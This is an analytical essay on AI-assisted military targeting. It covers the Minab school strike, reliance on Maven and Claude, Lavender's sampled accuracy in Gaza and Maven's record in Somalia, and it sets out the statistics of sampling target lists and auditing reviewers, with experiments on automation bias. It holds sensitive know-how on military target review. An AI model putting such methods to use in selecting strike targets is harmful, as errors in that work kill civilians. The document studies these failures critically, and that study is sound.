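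Other checks could have caught the mistake. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by the intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally also review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any anomaly for closer image analysis. But reviewers who saw only the existing, outdated record would have had little reason to suspect an anomaly.

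### Which records staff updated first

Analysts updated some of the records before the war. Short of time, they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed to pose the most direct threat to US forces. They left fixed sites for later, and many of those still had old records when the bombing started. This account of the triage, like that of the override, comes from CNN's unnamed sources.

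The order made sense for protecting American troops. A launcher that survives the first hour can fire at them in the second, and a week-old report of its position is probably useless. A building doesn't move, so old coordinates can still be accurate enough to hit it.

A building's use can change while its coordinates stay the same. The triage gave priority to records whose errors would cause a missed target, and left until last many whose errors could lead to a strike on civilians. A queue that also considered possible civilian harm might have given high priority to a building beside a base, especially one with a ten-year-old record.

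Re-vetting fixed sites last would have been much safer if the force had also delayed striking them. When a target poses too little immediate threat to be re-vetted early, the strike can often wait a few days for the check. Planners could answer that a base is most worth attacking on the first day, before its personnel and equipment disperse. That might justify hurrying the check on the base, but it is a much weaker reason to strike every building that an old record placed inside it, since staff could have approved the parts they had confirmed and left out the rest.

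According to Bloomberg's sources, the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault shortened the time for finalising the target list. The time pressure came from this order rather than from the enemy's movements, and a smaller first wave would have given the same analysts longer for each record.

### Fewer people to look for civilians

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had also shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the Pentagon had once assigned around 200 people to this work and that the administration eliminated about 90% of it. Central Command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. The figures come from former personnel and an unnamed source, but two newsrooms reported the cut from ten to one.

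Zee News describes these teams as mapping civilian surroundings, judging whether noncombatants are present and working out less dangerous ways to strike. They could serve as an independent check, because someone who starts by looking for schools does not have to rely on the target record. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site.

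It is less certain that the full team would have found the school. At half an hour per target, ten people working ten hours a day could check 200 targets a day, so a list of 1,000 would take them five days and one person 50. Officials say the order for the assault came only in the last days of February, which would have been too late for even ten people to check everything. But the compound had been on file for years, so a standing team could have started much earlier, and a school next to a base is the kind of place it would look for. A team that found the school would still have needed the authority to delay the strike, or a commander willing to listen.

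Target specialists were in short supply too. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, The Decoder reports. He said that by 2017 he could hardly find people for such posts. Still, he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

### How much of the blame belongs to AI

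Many commentators immediately suspected AI because US forces were using Maven and Claude. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people instead. They said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that analysts had overlooked the changes in the images or failed to record them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, also blames the Defense Department rather than AI.

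Bloomberg's later investigation attributes a larger role to software. It draws on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials, some involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their claim that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected the software to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven cut work on target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

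Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. If that is right, staff may have been relying before the strike on a check that Maven did not yet perform. It does not show whether such automatic flags would help much.

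These accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how a wrong record got into the target database, and Bloomberg's explain why staff did not question it later. Neither account depends on a program having chosen the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack it. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions, while AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

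Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. CNN's sources say that commanders bypassed warnings, while Bloomberg's say that staff relied on software to find problems and it did not. Both could be true if MIDB and MARS displayed a general warning about age while Maven flagged nothing specific about Minab. Junior staff might then have taken the lack of a Maven alert to mean there was no problem, while their superiors cleared the age warnings. Trust in Maven could also have made the override easier, since an officer who expects software to catch any serious problem has less reason to worry about an old date. No published evidence shows that anyone reasoned this way.

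If CNN's sources are right, the commanders' decision to override the warnings matters most, because re-vetting could have corrected the record regardless of what Maven had missed. Maven probably still made that decision more tempting. A two-hour check on each target is a far more noticeable delay when a headquarters can assemble a list in minutes than when the list takes hours to prepare.

### An investigation without a published report

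The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and staff completed them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's second CNN report on the case that month.

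Cohen's three sources said the omission was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One said the Pentagon was "in damage control" after the agency's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the President. A US official told Cohen that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. This explanation has some merit, because the New York Times had reported that Central Command created the target's coordinates using outdated data from the agency, so the agency would have been reviewing its own work. But another source said both inquiries could have proceeded at the same time, with the agency's analysis used as evidence.

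Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the independent investigation and that the Pentagon would share the truth "when we have it". Members of Congress say the general submitted an initial report in April. Central Command has kept it since and, according to Cohen's sources, allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews revealed. Commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran might therefore not have known which shortcuts had failed at Minab. The official who defended the delay said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which fits the reported history of the database.

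President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has since found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The finding concerns the attack and its legality, and does not confirm who saw the warnings or why those people went ahead.

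By mid-October the Pentagon had still published no findings. Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues they intended to hold the report until at least after the congressional elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon officially said it was continuing. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, so the 30 days would not start until the Pentagon declared the work finished.

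## Checking a sample of targets, and checking results afterwards

A headquarters that cannot review every nominated target can review some of them and use the results to decide about the rest. It can also investigate strikes afterwards to find out how many approved targets were wrong. Both methods take far less labour than a full review and can measure how well tools and reviewers perform. But a commander may treat a good average result as a reason to stop examining individual targets, as officers say happened with Lavender in Gaza.

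### How factories use samples

A buyer who receives 10,000 fuses cannot test them all, because testing a fuse destroys it. He can test 100 chosen at random and accept the lot if no more than two fail. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed this method, acceptance sampling, in the 1920s, and the US military used it to inspect ammunition in the Second World War.

Let n be the number of items tested, a the largest number of failures the buyer will tolerate, and e the share of the lot that is defective. For a large lot, the chance that the buyer accepts it is:

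P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) × eᵏ × (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = a

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. With n = 100 and a = 2, the results are:

| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the buyer accepts it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The buyer sets the limit before testing anything, so nobody can change it to suit the result. If a lot fails, he sends it back or, where testing does no damage, has every item inspected. A lot that passes still contains defects. If 1% of the 10,000 fuses are defective, about 100 are duds, which the buyer accepts because he can replace them.

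### The sample behind Lavender's lists

About two weeks into the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked several hundred of the names Lavender had selected and found about 90% of them correct. According to Abraham, the army then let officers adopt the program's lists wholesale. The Israeli military says analysts must examine every target individually.

Suppose staff drew 300 names at random and found 270 correct. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share found correct, is:

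p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a range of about 87% to 93%. If the result applied to all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, between about 2,400 and 5,000 of them would be wrongly marked, with a best estimate of 3,700. A sample of 300 names is about as informative about a list of 37,000 as about one of 10,000. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to between 3,000 and 4,400, but staff would remove only the 90 or so wrong names they found, leaving the errors in the rest of the list.

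The arithmetic also assumes that the checkers were always right. If they recognised only 80% of the wrong names, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 12.5%, or about 4,600 people. They could easily miss some if they relied on the same phone records as the program, because a phone that has passed from a fighter to someone else would still look like the fighter's in those records. The rate also depends on what they counted as an error. Abraham reports that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to armed groups. One checker might count marking such a person as correct, and another might count it as an error.

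The sample gave an estimated error rate of 10%, and commanders decided that thousands of wrong names were tolerable. If the army had decided beforehand to accept a list only if at most 5% of its names were wrong, 30 errors in a sample of 300 would have been a clear failure.

People make mistakes too, so the errors from that decision should be compared with those that individual review would have left. The comparison does not favour wholesale approval. If a half-hour review catches 80% of wrong names, as in the invented example used earlier, reviewing the whole list would have cut 3,700 wrong names to about 740.

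### Individuals, changed lists and rare errors

If 90% of a list is correct, a name picked from it at random has a 10% chance of being wrong, and staff still have no evidence about that man beyond what the program used. They might learn within minutes that he is a policeman who shares a surname with a fighter, but only if someone opens his file.

The estimate also applies only to the list that staff sampled. Suppose a program selects 10,000 names, of which 9,000 are correct. Commanders want more targets, so staff lower the cut-off score and add 5,000 names, of which only 3,000 are correct. Accuracy falls to 80% and the number of wrong names rises from 1,000 to 3,000, but the estimate on file is still 90%. Staff reportedly lowered Lavender's cut-off when targets ran short, and they needed a new sample each time they did.

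Accuracy can also fall even if nobody changes the program. As a war goes on, families flee, share houses and hand phones to one another, so a link between a phone and a fighter that was correct in October may be wrong by December.

Small samples are especially poor at finding rare errors. If a share r of a long list consists of protected sites, such as schools and clinics, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is:

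(1 − r)ⁿ

If ten of the 10,000 buildings on a list (0.1%) are schools or clinics, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Staff would need to check about 3,000 buildings to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they find no protected sites in a sample of 300, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that such sites make up less than about 1% of the list, which could still mean nearly 100 buildings.

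A single accuracy figure also weights every mistake equally, whether it is an empty shed recorded as a weapons store or a full school recorded as a barracks.

### Choosing what to sample

Staff can learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the list into groups and sampling each one separately (stratified sampling). They might group names by score, the kind of intelligence behind them or how recent that intelligence is.

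Suppose that 33,300 of 37,000 names rest on several sources, and 6% of them are wrong. The other 3,700 each rest on a single phone record, and 46% of them are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%. A random sample of 300 names would include only about 30 from the single-record group, so the estimate of that group's error rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. If staff instead sampled 150 names from each group, that margin would shrink to eight points.

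The headquarters could then review all 3,700 weaker names. At half an hour each, this would take 50 reviewers less than four days. If they caught 80% of the wrong names they reviewed, they would remove about 1,360 people, or 37% of all the wrong names on the list, with a tenth of the work of reviewing everyone.

Risk-based sampling directs more checks to targets where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm, such as buildings beside a clinic or targets whose records nobody has updated for years. US doctrine similarly reserves vetting by the national intelligence agencies for high-risk targets. But a building recorded as a barracks may now contain a clinic that its file doesn't mention, so staff should still pick some targets at random. When they estimate the error rate of the whole list, they also need to correct for having checked more of the risky targets, or the estimate will be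 too high.

### Auditing the reviewers

The sample in Gaza measured the tool's error rate. A headquarters also needs to know its reviewers' catch rate, which requires counting the wrong targets they approve as well as the ones they reject. Rejections are easy to count, but wrong approvals look like any other approved target until somebody examines them again. In the earlier example, tools nominate 5,000 targets a day, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers with six minutes per target reject 28 of the wrong ones and approve 72. Auditors could re-examine ten approved targets a day, chosen at random, for two hours each. That would take 20 of the reviewers' 500 hours and shorten each ordinary review by about 15 seconds.

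After a month, the auditors would have examined 300 approved targets and found about four wrong ones. They could not yet estimate the true catch rate of 28% precisely, since four errors in 300 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 14% to 61%. After three months, the range would still be about 19% to 42%. A war may end before such an audit gives a precise estimate, but a commander who believed that reviewers caught nearly everything could learn from the first month's result that they did not.

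Staff could measure the reviewers' catch rate more quickly by slipping 200 targets they know to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the true catch rate were 28%, the result would probably fall between 22% and 34%. The test cases have to resemble real errors, and someone must remove every one before it reaches a strike list.

Sampling works well for these purposes because they concern a process, which an average can describe. A sample can also show why targets are wrong. If 20 of the 30 wrong names in a sample came from phones that had changed hands, staff could check the remaining names for that problem, which would do more good than knowing that the list was 90% correct.

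### Learning from strikes

An investigation after a strike can use evidence that reviewers did not have, such as images of the wreckage, hospital records and witnesses. But an ordinary damage assessment mainly establishes whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it destroyed. A strike that destroys a school recorded as a barracks can pass that assessment. To measure how well targets were reviewed, investigators have to check whether the target was correctly identified in its folder.

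They also need to distinguish wrong targets from other causes of civilian harm. Civilians may die because reviewers mistook a family's car for a fighter's, because they identified a fighter correctly but missed the people beside him, or because a commander knowingly accepted the risk. More vetting could prevent the mistaken identification, but it would not change the commander's decision.

A strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 shows how hard it can be to classify a case. American special forces were raiding the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reports that Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The blast tore off the right arm of a man named Barakat and killed two friends who were driving him home. He said they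 had just finished work at an olive press.

If Barakat's account is true, the detection was correct because there was a vehicle, but treating it as a threat was a mistake. A test of the software's accuracy would not have counted that mistake. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In the same investigation, which The Intercept published jointly with Airwars in November 2026, Shabibi looked for signs that Maven had changed the civilian toll in Somalia. US forces there were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, and received Maven at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so he could compare the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of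 the article, gives the counts from which the last row of this table follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

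The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The gap is between about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 32 of 153 (slightly more than one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than 20% of the time.

The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) notes that it also moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command. Bot Mutiny adds that the military came to make more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes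 or the harm from each one.

Amnesty International's separate count suggests that the rules mattered more than the software, at least at first. SpaceWar (2019) reports that US strikes surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year and 47 in 2018, just under four a month in both periods, so the pace barely changed during Maven's first year. It then rose to 12 a month, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Improvements to the software might explain that increase, but so might a decision to fight harder.

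It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven. Manson, whose book is the source for Maven's arrival date, says that analysts soon gave up on it in the first trials there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

Airwars's counts are minimum figures and may miss deaths in areas that al-Shabaab controls. But an analysis carried by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, argues that Airwars attributes some strikes to the United States even when the sources do not directly implicate the United States. Its examples come from 2023, so they don't show how many of the earlier entries are wrong.

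The data therefore cannot establish that Maven caused more civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this claim and weaken any argument that cites Somalia as proof that AI protects civilians. But they would look much the same if Maven had prevented a few deaths while looser rules caused many more.

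### Harm that nobody confirms

Official records would have been even less useful for such a comparison. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, according to internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020). In February 2020 the command still acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for 2019. That April, it acknowledged that one strike in February 2019 had killed two civilians and injured three. Until then, no one could have used the official record for that year to calculate how many mistakes reviewers had missed.

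The standard of proof contributes to this. Residents reported that US strikes killed 10 to 12 civilians near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* (2026) reports that Africa Command confirmed it had carried out strikes in the area but found that the evidence did not make its responsibility more likely than not. The command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. That standard may suit a decision about blame. But to measure how well review works, a case with a 40% chance of being a mistake should stay on record as doubtful, because ten such cases probably include about four mistakes.

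The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most incidents of civilian casualties since 2001 had gone uninvestigated. When there is an inquiry, it may examine only whether staff followed the rules. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon investigation of a 2018 strike in Somalia that acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child but found that staff had followed standard procedures. If that is correct, the procedures themselves needed examining.

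Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong targets, reject 28 and approve 72. The force strikes all 72, and later investigations confirm only ten of those strikes as mistakes. The reviewers' apparent catch rate is then 28 out of 38, or 74%, when the true rate is 28%. If investigators confirmed none, the apparent rate would be 100%. A force that investigates less will therefore seem to have better reviewers. It could avoid this bias by investigating a random share of all its strikes, including those that drew no complaint. It could also record which tool nominated each target and how long its review took.

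Larry Lewis, who advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, considers this kind of checking more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the biggest risk concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same mistakes faster. He argues that a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects.

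His argument is convincing as an account of how armed forces learn, and it applies equally to a force that uses no AI. But later checks cannot replace a review before the strike, because they come too late for the people a mistake has killed. They help other civilians only if the results arrive while the force is still choosing targets. Nearly nine months after the school strike in Minab, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings.

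## What reviewers catch when they are hurried and shown a machine's answer

Armed forces rarely disclose how many wrong targets their reviewers catch, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the experiments closest to targeting. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from what they believed was either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

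Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. The researchers measured it only in the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to settle the question. Members of the public switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0% of these rounds, and cadets in 3.9%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it misled the public 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

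Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Another possibility is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

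### Earlier experiments on automation bias

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments. Those with the computer missed events that it did not flag (errors of omission). They also followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The West Point experiment could measure only errors of commission. Some officials suggest that US staff before the Minab strike took the lack of an alert from Maven to mean that the intelligence was current. If so, that was an error of omission.

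The 702 members of the public came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they measured how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong, and because the advice was right half the time, a change could easily be a correction. The result for people with the most background is also uncertain because there were few of them. Only 25 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

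### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer who approves a wrong target may have been unable to tell it from a correct one, or may have had doubts that seemed too weak to act on. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each problem.

Suppose that every target raises some amount of doubt in a reviewer's mind, and she rejects it if the doubt exceeds a certain level. Wrong targets raise more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap because the reports on a correct target can also conflict. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average doubt that wrong and correct targets raise, in standard deviations. The threshold, k, is how far above the average for correct targets her doubt must be before she says no. If doubt follows a bell curve, then:

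Catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

Share of correct targets rejected = Φ(−k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 nominated targets, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | d′ | k | Wrong targets rejected (of 100) | Correct targets rejected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has time, rejects readily | 2 | 1 | 84 | 143 |
| Has time, rejects reluctantly | 2 | 2 | 50 | 20 |
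| Hurried, rejects readily | 1 | 1 | 50 | 143 |
| Hurried, rejects reluctantly | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |

Hurrying lowers a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) because the reviewer gathers less evidence. If the pieces of evidence are independent and equally informative, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so a reviewer who reads a quarter of the file has half the sensitivity of one who reads all of it.

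Two of the reviewers in the table each catch 50 wrong targets, but for different reasons. The hurried one needs more time, while the reluctant one has enough time and needs a reason to reject more readily. A headquarters could tell them apart with test cases whose answers it knows, because the hurried reviewer would also reject many correct targets. A machine's answer could cause either problem, since a reviewer who trusts the tool may read less of the file or may want stronger doubts before she contradicts it.

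### Rare mistakes and the prevalence effect

People miss things more often when those things are rare, as mistakes are in target review. Psychologists call this tendency the prevalence effect and usually study it by having people search pictures for an item, such as a weapon in an X-ray of luggage. In the original experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures containing the item fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

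The cause seems to be mainly a higher threshold. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found the item 58% of the time when it was in half the pictures and 40% when it was in a tenth. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. By the formulas above, d′ hardly changed (2.3 and 2.4), while k rose from 2.1 to 2.7. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and also found a large shift in the threshold (1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The effect was not reliably smaller in professional searchers than in novices.

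A higher threshold can be sensible when wrong targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 considers approving a wrong target and rejecting a correct one equally bad. If 10% of targets are wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes with k at 2.1 and catches 46% of the wrong ones. If a better tool cuts the share of wrong targets to 2%, her best k rises to 2.9 and she catches only 17%. But if approving a wrong target is 49 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, her best k is 1 even when only 2% are wrong, and she catches 84%.

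A more accurate tool can lower the catch rate even if reviewers have as much time as before. If reviewers came to expect almost every target to be correct, the 28% catch rate assumed earlier for six-minute reviews might be too high. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The laboratory figures may overstate the effect for targeting. Caruso and colleagues found that people's threshold for reporting a rare item shifts more when they learn after every case whether they were right, and target reviewers seldom get that feedback. In some classification tasks without it, people became more willing to report the rare item. But reviewers can learn from other sources that mistakes are rare. An accuracy estimate, such as the 90% that Israeli staff reportedly had for Lavender, could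 raise their threshold for reporting a mistake before they open a file.

Some misses may come from mind wandering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, giving a bored reviewer twice as long on each case may just give her mind more time to wander.

### Experts under time pressure

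*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

The AI helped on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Hurried experts with the AI were therefore slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it.

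The AI made the estimates more accurate but did not improve the yes-or-no decisions that depend on them. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Some of the experts might have changed their minds after two weeks even without the AI.

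Time pressure did not make such reversals more common; 19 of the 38 occurred under the countdown. The errors in those 19 cases were larger on average (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but with so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap that large. The evidence is clearer that experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were hurried.

Accounts of other research on time pressure conflict. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper about measuring how much programmers rely on AI, cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools. Rosbach and colleagues wrote one of the seven, yet they call the findings mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The effect may depend on whether accepting the machine's answer is quicker than working out one's own. The pathologists had all the evidence in front of them even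 during the countdown. For a target reviewer, accepting may take one click, while checking means opening the folder, so time pressure probably favours accepting.

Heavy workloads can also change how people check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The study examined how participants experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it is weak evidence that the selective methods find more errors.

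### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than your own judgment. Kahn and colleagues report it in 45.1% of rounds for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, far more often than automation bias. These figures are almost certainly too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. A rate of 45% would therefore mean that people rejected about 90% of correct advice. Most of them had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

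*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, defines under-reliance more strictly, counting only cases where the AI is right, the user ignores it and the user's decision is wrong. By that definition, the cadets' rate would be much lower, but the published totals are not detailed enough to calculate it.

Research on estimates provides better evidence that people underuse advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their first estimate towards someone else's, when moving halfway would usually be more accurate. The experts in their own study moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. But the AI was very accurate on roughly half the images and often wrong on the rest, so they would have done better to follow it closely on some images and ignore it on others.

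Relying too much on automated systems and wrongly rejecting their answers have both contributed to deaths in war. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents involving Patriot missile systems in 2003, in which three people died. They attribute the deaths partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress.

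Wrongly rejecting a machine's advice is the safer mistake when the machine proposes a target, but not when it warns against one. Rejecting a proposed target usually results only in a missed strike. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly overrode correct re-vetting warnings from software, although CNN's sources say they did so for speed, not out of distrust.

### Which remedies have evidence

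Planted errors have the most direct experimental support of the common remedies. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

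The benefit was narrow, though. When 160 students had to look for either a T or an O, planting one letter did not help them find the other if it never appeared in the test displays. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68% to 76% because they less often overlooked the letter completely. They did not become reliably better at recognising a letter they had looked at. A headquarters that planted targets with wrong coordinates might therefore catch more wrong coordinates without catching more phones that had changed hands.

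Planted cases also take time. Adding 50 to 250 increases the workload by a fifth, and the students had no deadline. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having a second person screen the images. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including filming people as they searched and making them wait before they could answer. A minimum review time may therefore not be enough on its own.

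The evidence for training is much weaker than its popularity suggests. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training military users of AI to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training being effective, but cadets were not randomly assigned to training, and people who choose an army career may differ from others in many ways. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could even make beginners rely on AI more. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, but their experience came from years of practice in their own field.

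Explanations may persuade reviewers without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model changed how often people relied on the AI's predictions but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. If a language model drafts the case for a strike, as Claude reportedly did in the Iran war, a well-written justification might win approval without helping the reviewer judge the target. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make users verify the output independently, which takes time a hurried reviewer does not have.

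Confidence information can help only if it is accurate. Participants in the West Point experiment were told that some advice came from an extensively tested source and the rest from a source still in testing. Cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time for the tested source and 4.6% for the other, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the two sources were equally accurate, so paying attention to the testing information could not have improved the cadets' decisions. The experiment also did not test a separate confidence score for each case, which a targeting program would usually display.

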